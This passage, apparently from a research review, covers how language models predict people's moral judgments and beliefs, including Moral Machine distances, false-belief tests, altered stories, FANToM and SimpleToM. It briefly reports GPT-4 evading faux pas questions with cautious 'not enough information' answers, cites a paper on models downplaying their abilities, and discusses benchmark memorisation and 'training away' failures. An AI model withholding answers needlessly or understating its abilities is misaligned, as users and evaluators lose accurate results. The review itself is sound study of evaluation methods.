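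*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that four early models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans and larger groups, but were more uncompromising about them. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. GPT-4's effect for humans over pets was above 0.9, meaning it spared the humans at least 95% of the time. A model that always sides with the majority would have an effect of 1 and count as 0.4 away from people on this factor. The measure thus treats consistency as an error, and a person who always saved the humans would also count as 0.4 away.

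Larger open models tended to make moral judgments closer to people's, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance doubled from 0.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 1.6 for Llama 3.1. Distances for versions of GPT-4 ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, while most of the later GPT-4o and o1 models were between 0.9 and 1.0.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, fitted a curve to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using estimates for companies that don't disclose the size of their models:

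*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

Here *S* is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore reduces the distance by 21%. Size accounts for half of the variation between models on the logarithmic scale.

A useful baseline for these distances, which the papers don't emphasise, is a model that flips a coin. It would have an effect of zero for every factor, which is at least 1.1 away from people, based on the rounded human values in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's paper. One of Takemoto's fitted models gives a typical distance of about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1 trillion. So the typical model with fewer than 10 billion parameters was further from people than a coin-flipping model would be. Part of the gain with size may come from larger models being better able to follow the scenario at all, since several small models tended to save pets or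 smaller groups.

Release date did not improve the fit once Takemoto had accounted for model size. Developers have learned to build more capable models with a given number of parameters, so if general capability brought models closer to people, newer models should have been closer than older ones of the same size. However, 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025, so a trend would have been hard to detect. Reasoning before answering brought models closer to people, especially small models. The coefficients imply that it reduced the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion.

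These results may also depend on the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. The Moral Machine studies use the "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels. If labels sway small models more than large ones, some of the apparent improvement with model size comes from larger models being less sensitive to format.

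### Giving a judgment and predicting one

Almost all of these studies ask a model which act is better and then compare its answer with people's. To predict people, the model would have to say what people would choose. A person can do both, as when a vegetarian thinks it wrong to eat meat but knows that most of her neighbours disagree.

The difference matters most where developers have reasons to shape a model's own answers. In the Moral Machine data, people slightly favour saving those who are physically fit (an effect of 0.2) and those of high social status (0.3). Claude 3 Opus and two related models favoured the less fit and those of lower status, with effects of about −0.5 and −0.3. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models draw protective principles like this from their training text and apply them too rigidly. Post-training against discrimination could have the same effect. Either way,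 the model's answers move further from people's, although it might have predicted people's preferences correctly if asked.

Post-training can change a language model's own moral judgments without removing its knowledge of what people believe, because the model's answer depends on the request. During pretraining, the model learns from text in which people argue for many moral positions and from text that reports how common those positions are. Post-training then raises the probability of approved answers when a user asks the assistant for a judgment. There is much less reason to alter the answer to "What share of Americans would call this wrong?", because an approved answer to that question is an accurate one. Post-training could still damage the model's knowledge of people's views, since both kinds of answer come from the same parameters, but it doesn't have to erase that knowledge to change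 the model's own judgments.

The 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues provides some evidence that it does survive. As with the General Social Survey, models usually came much closer to the real spread of opinion when the researchers asked for the distribution of human ratings than when they collected 500 of a model's own ratings. Models also predicted which scenarios people would find confusing, with correlations of 0.31 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. They improved less at predicting how much people would disagree. When models estimated the standard deviation of the ratings, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

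In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models only to predict how appropriate Americans would, on average, rate the behaviour in 555 scenarios. Each scenario combined an everyday behaviour with a setting, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. Those of GPT-5, a later model, were closer than the ratings of 97.8% of participants.

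The comparison was uneven because the participants gave their own ratings while the models estimated the average. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared norm. That is plausible for belching in an elevator but much less so for abortion, where people know that others disagree and don't adjust their answers. Even on norms, GPT-4.5 made some odd mistakes. For example, it predicted an average rating of 3.02 out of 9 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72.

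Asking for a prediction doesn't always remove the assistant's influence. SimBench asked models to forecast how groups of people would answer, and they still scored poorly on moral dilemmas. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models answered questions about motives as simulated respondents and reported more virtuous motives than people do. This was also true of four Claude models from autumn 2026. Researchers have tried to counter such effects with explicit instructions, such as a prompt in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) that asks for an average human's answer and tells the model not to reflect its own nature as a language model. In contrast, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas as people. When a model objected that, as an AI, it had no moral preferences, the researchers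 told it to choose anyway, which makes its answer hard to read as a forecast of anyone's view.

Models' own moral judgments can also exaggerate human biases. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models had a stronger *omission bias* than people, more often favouring doing nothing over acting. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so reversing the wording could reverse their advice.

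Researchers can separate omission bias from a preference for "no" by wording the same question both ways. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 50% of the time to "Should I refrain from reporting my colleague?" It favours inaction in 80% of its answers to the first question and 50% of its answers to the second, or 65% on average. The omission bias is therefore 15 points above an even split, and the preference for "no" adds another 15 points in the first wording and subtracts 15 in the second. A researcher who asked only the first question would attribute all 30 points to omission bias. Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to post-training, which fits the view that post-training can move a model's verdicts away from people's.

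### Disagreement between countries and between people

A model that predicts average American opinion may do much worse elsewhere. Dillion and colleagues tested this in 2026 with questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which covered 32 countries. The data came out in August 2025, after both models had finished training. GPT-4.1's predictions of each country's average answers correlated at 0.60 with the real averages, and Llama 3.3 70B's correlated at 0.50. But Llama had the smaller mean squared error, 0.34 against 0.43.

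These correlations mix differences between questions with differences between countries, so they could be positive even if a model gave every country the same forecast. Accuracy varied between countries. GPT-4.1's mean squared error was between 0.25 and 0.31 in its five best countries, which included the United States and Hungary, and between 0.59 and 0.84 in its five worst, which included Denmark and Japan. The best and worst countries differed between the two models. India was among Llama's best, so a shortage of Western training text can't fully explain the variation.

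The researchers also gave Llama the demographic profiles of 16,000 respondents, including their age, education, religion and country, and had it answer as each of them. Across about 547,000 answers, the correlation between Llama's answers and the respondents' was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for 8% of the variation. Even this overstates how well the model distinguished between individuals, because it again includes differences between questions. The average of the correlations calculated for each respondent across the questions was also 0.28, but it has the same weakness. The relevant test would compare respondents from one country on one question at a time.

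Llama's stated confidence was only slightly higher when its prediction for a respondent was more accurate (the correlation with error was −0.14). On the American moral scenarios, GPT-5's confidence was lower when people disagreed more, but it was almost unrelated to the model's own error (−0.02). An assistant with the same weakness could warn its principal that a question is controversial, but not that it has misjudged the principal's view. But the profiles contained no moral opinions, so these results are a poor guide to what a model could predict from a record of someone's earlier judgments.

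## Classic theory-of-mind tests and their altered versions

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Surveys and moral scenarios show whether a model knows what people tend to think, whereas a theory-of-mind test consists of a short story and a question about what one character believes or will do, so the answer depends on what that character has seen and heard. Language models improved quickly on such tests between 2022 and 2024, but researchers disagree about how much of the gain came from better reasoning about beliefs and how much from familiarity with a well-known type of story.

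### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the *false-belief task* in 1983 to study how young children understand other people's mistaken beliefs. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes back, not knowing that the cat was moved. Where will he look for it? The right answer is the basket, but young children often say the box because they know the cat is there.

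Psychologists call this version *unexpected transfer*. In the *unexpected contents* version, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. She reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate.

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model has followed John's beliefs. The model could name the basket because the story mentions the basket more often than the box, or because the right answer in stories like this is usually the place the object was moved from. Researchers therefore add control versions. The table shows how three simple rules would do on the original story and two controls.

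| Version | Right answer | Name the original place | Name the last place mentioned | Name the cat's real place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark moves the cat to the box while John is away | Basket | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mark moves a toy to the box while John is away | Basket | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Mark moves the cat to the box while John watches | Box | Wrong | Right | Right |

The version with the toy helps explain failures, since a model that gets both of the first two versions wrong may just be repeating the last place mentioned. The version in which John watches helps check successes, because a model that always names the original place will get it wrong.

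Unlike the survey questions in earlier sections, these questions have the same right answer for everyone. Anyone in John's position would look in the basket, so a model can get full marks without information about John. The tests measure whether a model can work out what people believe from what they have seen, which is only part of predicting a particular person.

### Kosinski's battery

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave false-belief stories to successive OpenAI models and revised the test several times. The revisions greatly lowered the score of one model, davinci-003. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that it scored 93% in what appears to be the first version, a result said to match a nine-year-old's. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites a version in which it scored 35%. In the final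 paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), it scored 20%.

The final test was much harder to pass by following a simple rule. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task combined a false-belief story with three controls in which the character's belief was true, for example because the container was open or someone had revealed what was inside. Kosinski also added a reversed version of each story, swapping the two places or the two contents. A model got credit for a task only if it handled all eight stories correctly, so a model that always named the original place would score zero.

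GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes this as comparable to the performance of six-year-olds, but the human figures came from past studies rather than from children who took the same test.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes progress look more sudden. If errors on the eight stories in each task were independent, a model that got 82% of individual stories right would solve about 20% of the tasks, and one that got 96.5% right would solve about 75%. The jump between davinci-003 and GPT-4 could reflect a rise of 14 or 15 percentage points in accuracy on individual stories.

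*Making sense of transformer success* links Kosinski's results to model size. By its account, models with fewer than 100 billion parameters showed no theory of mind, GPT-3.5 with 175 billion did about as well as a three-year-old, and GPT-4 with over a trillion did about as well as a seven-year-old. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and the models also differed in training. In the version of the study where davinci-003 scored 35%, davinci-001 scored 10%, although observers generally assume that the two had the same number of parameters. Better training probably explains that part of the improvement.

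### Ullman's alterations

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski's first results in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed details of the popcorn and cat stories so that the original answer was no longer right, then measured the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each way of completing a sentence about what Sam or John believed.

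| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Original place | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around | Original place | 97% |
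| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Original place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Original place | 99% |

In the original stories, GPT-3.5 had given 99% to chocolate and 98% to the basket, which were the correct answers. The friend's warning lowered the probability of chocolate by 2 percentage points, and Mark's phone call lowered the probability of the basket by 1. A model that followed the characters' beliefs should have moved almost all of that probability to other answers.

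Small changes in wording could also produce the right answer. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, popcorn, a 58% probability when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loved eating. Ullman's earlier draft had reported that the model got this wrong, and he traced the difference to an extra space in the prompt.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. A machine might answer a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly and then fail on 213 × 261. Its accuracy would be 99%, but the one failure would suggest that it had memorised a multiplication table.

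Some of his stories are less clear than that multiplication problem. The phone-call version still includes the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which gives a reader some reason to think John is misinformed. If Sam can neither read nor see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains popcorn either, yet the model had to complete a sentence about what she believed was in it.

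Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues add that people still did significantly better than the models. The human errors weaken the claim that the changes are trivial, but they don't fully explain away the models' errors.

The transparent bag may also test something other than theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, modified that story step by step to find out what caused the errors. Their results suggest that models often fail to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that makes this mistake could still be able to reason about beliefs if told what Sam had recognised, but its prediction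 of Sam's behaviour is wrong whatever the cause of the error.

A different explanation is that developers trained models on false-belief tasks. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suggest that such training would make a model attribute false beliefs to characters in any story with the familiar structure. GPT-3.5's errors fit this prediction, but they would also fit a model trained on ordinary web text that contained many such stories.

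Evidence is mixed on whether later models pass the altered stories. GPT-4 solved most of Kosinski's tasks, which include controls with open containers and informed characters. But both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly when Strachan and colleagues tested them in late 2023 on alterations like Ullman's. Kosinski's controls may be easier because an open container requires less inference than a transparent one.

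Few published results cover how the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 do on Ullman's own stories. Research on the classic tests often lags behind the models. For example, *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Current models may well pass all eight stories, but the stories and their answers have been online since 2023, so a perfect score would now be weak evidence. Ullman foresaw this problem and chose not to publish a systematic way to generate more alterations, because developers could train on its output.

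### Five tests and a large human sample

Strachan and colleagues tested more than false beliefs. Their *hinting* test requires working out an indirect request, and their *irony* test requires recognising that a speaker means the opposite of what they say. In the *strange stories*, the reader has to explain lies, misdirection and similar behaviour. The *faux pas* test is about people who say something hurtful by accident. About 50 people took each test, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 each took it in 15 separate chats. Including the follow-up experiments, the study had 1,907 human participants.

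All three models and nearly all the people answered the false-belief questions correctly. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and strange stories but did worse on irony, and Llama did worse than people on all three.

The faux pas test reversed this order. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The final question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. Llama was almost perfect and outscored people, while GPT-4 did much worse than people and GPT-3.5 got nearly everything wrong.

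GPT-4 erred mostly through caution, usually responding that the story did not contain enough information. Only 2 of 349 responses from the GPT models stated that the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 chose the expected answer every time.

A simpler explanation for Llama's success is that the expected answer to the final question is always no, so a model that assumes the speaker is ignorant will get full marks. To test this, the researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's words suggested ignorance, suggested knowledge or were neutral. People's and GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction, but Llama's did not differ significantly between the neutral stories and those that implied knowledge.

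Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, did not reuse the original faux pas data because its scoring accepted both "yes" and "no" for some human responses. This weakens the comparison with people on the original test. The later experiments are more informative because the correct answer varied between versions.

Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for the four published tests. GPT-4 did no worse on these than on the originals, which is evidence that it was not relying on memorised wording. But the new false-belief stories had the same plot as the old ones, so GPT-4 could still have relied on a memorised pattern.

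The researchers also explain why a false-belief task might be easier for a model than for a child. A child has to set aside what they know about the world to say what someone else believes, but a language model may have no viewpoint of its own to set aside. If so, a model that scores as well as six-year-olds does not necessarily have their social understanding.

### Beliefs about beliefs

People also reason about what others think about each other. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) tested up to six nested mental states. The reader's own mental state counts as the first, so "I think you believe that she knows" has three, and working out where John will look for his cat is a second-order task.

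The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words each and left them unpublished so they would stay out of training data. Each story came with 20 true-or-false statements. Ten were about mental states, with two at each order from two to six, and the other ten were about facts of similar complexity. The researchers took whichever of "true" or "false" had the higher total probability as the model's answer.

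The human score comes from 29,259 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom judged one statement. It uses the majority answer for each statement, so if 70% of the people judging each statement were right, the human score would be 100%. The benchmark therefore represents a crowd rather than a typical adult.

| | Parameters | Trained to follow instructions | Mental states correct | Facts correct |
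|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 35 billion | No | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | No | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | Yes | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Yes | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| People | | | 90.4% | 97.5% |

GPT-4's total score did not differ significantly from the human total. The abstract says that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at the sixth order, but the difference there, 93% against 82%, was not significant either. These two scores come from only 14 statements, each tested under four conditions to give 56 answers. GPT-4's lead was six answers, which could come from as few as two statements.

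Street and colleagues suggest that the potential for theory of mind may arise between 175 and 540 billion parameters, and that fine-tuning is then needed for a model to show it. PaLM and Flan-PaLM show that instruction training matters, since they have the same size and pretraining but their scores differ by 25 points. The evidence for a size threshold is weaker. It depends on comparing models from two companies, and GPT-3.5 did far better in Strachan and colleagues' tests, which allowed open-ended answers. In Street and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 answered "true" 44% of the time when the question mentioned "true" first and 23% when it mentioned "false" first.

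Another reason for doubt is that the three weak models also did poorly on the questions about facts, so their low scores on mental states may reflect trouble with reading the stories or answering in the required format. From PaLM to Flan-PaLM, scores on facts rose even more than scores on mental states. The results show that better models answer such questions better, but they don't isolate an improvement in reasoning about minds.

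### Surface patterns and memorised stories

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a range of theory-of-mind tasks and concluded that the models relied on surface cues. Models that did well on standard stories often failed on altered ones. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements.

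In one altered story, a hard drive labeled "video files" contains only audio files. An engineer's boss tells her this and asks her to ignore the label. She then reads the label. A model that associates misleading labels with false beliefs will wrongly predict that she expects video.

Hu and colleagues reply that wording can mislead a model for other reasons. The story introduces the label with the words "Yet, confusingly", and readers generally assume that a writer mentions details because they matter. The engineer's glance at the label might seem unimportant in a live scene, but the final sentence of the text emphasizes it. Hu and colleagues recommend control versions that test whether a model can handle the extra demands, such as unfamiliar words or physical reasoning, when it doesn't have to infer a belief.

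Surface patterns can also help a model pass. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne seeing. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. Swapping the two rooms would reveal this, because the correct answer would then be the bedroom.

Memorisation of test items is a separate problem, and there is direct evidence of it. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) checked whether models could reproduce stories from three benchmarks. Some models reproduced the story patterns of ToMi, a widely used set of false-belief tasks, or even whole items from it. None reproduced items from the other two, but a model can learn from text it cannot reproduce.

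Chan and colleagues tested ten models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, on stories in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Annotators corrected the translations so that each story and its questions had the same meaning in every language. Models generally understood the languages well, but their performance on questions about mental states varied by language. Memorised English stories could explain some of this variation, since a model that worked out beliefs from the events should depend less on the language of the story. Weaker reasoning in languages with less training text could also explain some of it.

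Hu and colleagues warn of a related problem they call *training away*. Researchers find a failure, the developer trains the model on similar examples, and the model then passes the test without reasoning any differently about other stories. Outsiders can't check for this when a company keeps its training data private and updates its models. Even unpublished stories reach the company when researchers submit them to its model, as Street and colleagues did with OpenAI's. Testing downloaded models avoids this problem, because a saved copy doesn't change.

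### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Much of the dispute comes from two standards of success that Hu and colleagues distinguish. *Behaviour-matching* requires a model to give the same answers as people, while *computation-matching* also requires it to reach those answers by the same kind of process. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a test in which an animal sees itself in a mirror with a red dot on its forehead. Touching the dot is supposed to show that the animal recognises itself, but an engineer could program a robot that doesn't recognise itself to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

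The same score can therefore support opposite conclusions. A model that got 190 standard false-belief stories right and all ten altered ones wrong would be 95% accurate, which is close to human by the behavioural standard. By the computational standard, the ten failures would suggest that it follows a rule about plots rather than working out what the characters know.

Kosinski argued that anyone who accepts these tests as valid for people should accept that models which pass them have theory of mind. Ullman disagrees, because we have other reasons to think that children reason about beliefs. Children have encountered far less text than a language model has, and we have reason to think their minds are structured differently. He compares this to hearing "have a nice day" from a person, who means it, and from a recorded message, which doesn't.

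The computational standard has a difficulty of its own, since psychologists don't agree on how people attribute mental states. One theory is that people use a model of how beliefs cause actions and apply it in reverse:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

Suppose an observer thinks John is equally likely to believe the cat is in the basket or the box, and has a 95% chance of going where he believes it is. If John walks to the basket, the observer should become 95% confident that John believes the cat is there. Other theories hold that people instead imagine what they would do in the same situation, or respond directly to visible cues. A model could fail to match one of these processes and still match the one people use.

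Researchers can also use language models to test how far experience with language alone could explain people's performance on false-belief tasks. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a study in which Sean Trott and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-3's word probabilities favoured each answer to a false-belief story. Whether the character knew the truth still helped to predict people's answers after the researchers had accounted for these probabilities. The probabilities therefore did not fully explain people's answers, though a stronger model might explain more.

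For forecasting, how a model reaches its predictions matters mainly in unfamiliar situations, because it determines which changes to a situation will cause errors. For example, GPT-3.5 made correct predictions about John in the original story but not in the version where Mark phones him.

### What a trend with model size can show

Tests of many open models show no simple relationship between size and performance. In *ToMBench* (2024), which covers several kinds of theory-of-mind task, an Alibaba model with only 14 billion parameters came close to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 outperformed people on false beliefs but scored 75.3% across all abilities, compared with 86.1% for people. False belief is a small part of theory of mind, and an assistant needs more than that to work out what someone wants. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses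 a classification with seven categories: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, perceptions and non-literal communication.

Differences in post-training make it harder to compare models by size. Street and colleagues note that when Max van Duijn and colleagues tested 11 models in 2023, none of the base models matched children, but models trained to follow instructions did. Small models may also fail to give usable answers. Strachan and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but both gave so many unusable responses, such as repeating the question, that the researchers doubted the quality of the data.

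Aoshima and Akiyama avoided unusable responses by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to two answer letters. They tested successive versions of small open models (1.4 to 8 billion parameters) from three developers. In one story, a jar of peanut butter contains an allergen that the label doesn't mention, and a shopper named Emily puts the jar in her trolley. The model must predict whether she will pay for it or refuse to buy it. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

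The Llama base models' scores on questions about facts in a story rose from 0.54 for Llama 2 to 0.56 for Llama 3 and 0.59 for Llama 3.1. Their scores on questions like the one about Emily fell from 0.46 to 0.34 and then 0.29. The newer models were more likely to predict that she would act on information she didn't have. But versions of Mistral's post-trained models improved on both kinds of question. Although the two kinds used different stories and all the models were small by current standards, better reading comprehension evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions of what an uninformed person will do.

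When scores rise with model size, the reason may be that larger models recall published stories better. Suppose a small model solves 50% of published stories and 50% of newly written ones, while a large model solves 95% and 70%. The gain is 45 points on published stories but only 20 on new ones, and the 25-point difference could come from memorisation. To conclude that it does, researchers would need to check that people find the two sets equally hard. In Strachan and colleagues' study, people found the new hinting and faux pas items easier than the published ones.

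Even a new story can follow a plot the model has memorised, so new stories also need matched controls. Suppose a small model gives the original place a probability of 60% when John is away and 50% in the matched control, where he watches the move. A large model gives it 90% and 80%. The large model looks much better on the standard false-belief story, but what John saw changes each model's prediction by only 10 points. The large model is more confident in the familiar answer but no better at accounting for what John knows.

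Pang and colleagues would go further and use tasks that differ from anything in the published literature in their structure, not just their names and objects. Memorised plots would then help a model less, but unfamiliar tasks also tend to be harder for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Questions about facts in the same stories can help show whether a model is failing for those other reasons.

Controlled training runs could test the remaining explanations. Researchers could take models of several sizes trained on the same public text, such as those by Held and colleagues, and give them newly written stories in matched versions. They could then remove similar stories from the training text and retrain the models. If the larger models still changed their predictions more when a character learned the truth, memorised false-belief stories could not explain the gain.

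## Using other people's beliefs in conversation and interaction

Asking a model where John will look for his cat tells it that John's beliefs matter, but in ordinary use it has to realise this without being told. Suppose a manager asks a model to write to a colleague who missed the meeting at which the team moved a deadline to Friday. If asked whether the colleague knows about the change, the model might correctly answer no, yet still write "as agreed, please send this by Friday", which would confuse her. To write a good message, it has to recognise that her knowledge matters, work out what she knows and choose words to suit. A question about her beliefs tests only the second step, and *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) notes that most theory-of-mind benchmarks consist of such questions.

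### Who knows what in a conversation

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) replaced short stories with 256 conversations that people join and leave. In one, Linda tells the others about her new golden retriever while Kailey is away getting a coffee. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers six types of question about this fact. Two ask what breed Kailey would think the dog is, one to be answered in the model's own words and one with a choice of two answers. The other four ask who could say what breed the dog is, or who knows that it is a golden retriever, either as a list of names or as a yes or no for each person.

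All these answers depend on who was present when Linda spoke, so a model that tracks this should get them all right. Kim and colleagues therefore gave credit for a fact only if every answer about it was correct. They left out the free-form question when comparing models with people. The models in the table reasoned step by step before answering, except for Flan-T5, which was trained further on other conversations from the benchmark.

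| | Facts with every answer correct |
|---|---|
| People | 87.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 53.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26.6% |
| GPT-4, October 2023 | 14.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the students who took part skipped the yes-or-no questions, which the researchers considered redundant for a person. The human figure also comes from only 32 sets of questions. But GPT-4's inconsistency is clear without a human baseline. In June, without step-by-step reasoning, it scored about 90 out of 100 on yes-or-no questions about who knew a stated fact, but it rarely answered every question about the same fact correctly.

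Size made almost no difference among the open models, but training on the task made a large one. After that training, Flan-T5 XL scored twice as high as GPT-4, despite having only about 3 billion parameters. It may have learned how these particular conversations signal that someone is leaving or returning, so its score doesn't show that it would do as well in other conversations.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of characters about whom GPT-4 answered every question correctly from 53% to 59% in June, but lowered Llama 2's share from 27% to 15%. With reasoning, models listed fewer people who had missed the information, but most models also left out more people who had heard it. Reasoning may have made the models less likely to say that anyone knew the information, rather than better at telling who did.

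These scores are for models from 2023, and later work has been slow to update them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), for example, took its FANToM results from another paper whose models were already somewhat old.

### From what someone knows to what they will do

FANToM's questions are all about what characters know. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether models can use that knowledge to predict and judge what people do. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, and whether she will pay for the chips or report them. It is then told that she paid and must say whether that was reasonable. The correct answers are that she is unaware of the mould, that she will pay and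 that paying was reasonable.

The 1,147 stories are set in places such as shops, hospitals and offices. They avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so the model has to infer what the character could know. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
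|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The larger Llama model scored 20 points higher than the smaller one at predicting behaviour but 45 points lower at judging it. Gu and colleagues suspect that the small model was guessing. The large one was wrong 90% of the time, too often to be guessing. It apparently judged Mary's purchase by what the reader knows about the chips rather than what she knows.

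The wording may contribute to the gap, because "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Was that a good idea?", and buying mouldy chips is not a good idea. But people were more consistent across the three questions, so the wording probably does not explain the whole gap. It also cannot explain the errors about behaviour.

In one of the stories GPT-4o got wrong, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. The task is to predict whether the neighbour will offer to help or will keep away and call animal control. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o chose the second answer. Its explanation was that helping would put the neighbour at risk of a bite, but it left out that the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake. Across all the stories, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 62.8% but slightly lowered the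 large Llama model's score.

Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped much more than a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, which did very little. With the reminder, GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.9%. Judgment improved less evenly, to 84.1% for Claude but only 42.2% for GPT-4o and 25.8% for the large Llama model. The reminder supplies the relevant belief when the model needs it, but in ordinary use the model would have to supply that belief itself.

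The best scores came from models trained to reason before answering, but GPT-5, the newest model tested, did worse on both applied questions than o1-preview, which came out almost a year earlier. Increasing o1's reasoning effort raised its behaviour score by only 1.4 points.

A model may have information about a belief without using it. Nguyen describes experiments in which simple classifiers could identify a character's beliefs from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models. Changing that activity also altered the models' answers about beliefs, so the information can affect what a model does.

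*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examines whether models lack the ability to apply beliefs or have it but fail to use it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing it a related question with the correct answer raised behaviour to 66.0% but lowered judgment to 14.0%, so helping a model with one use of a belief can make it worse at another.

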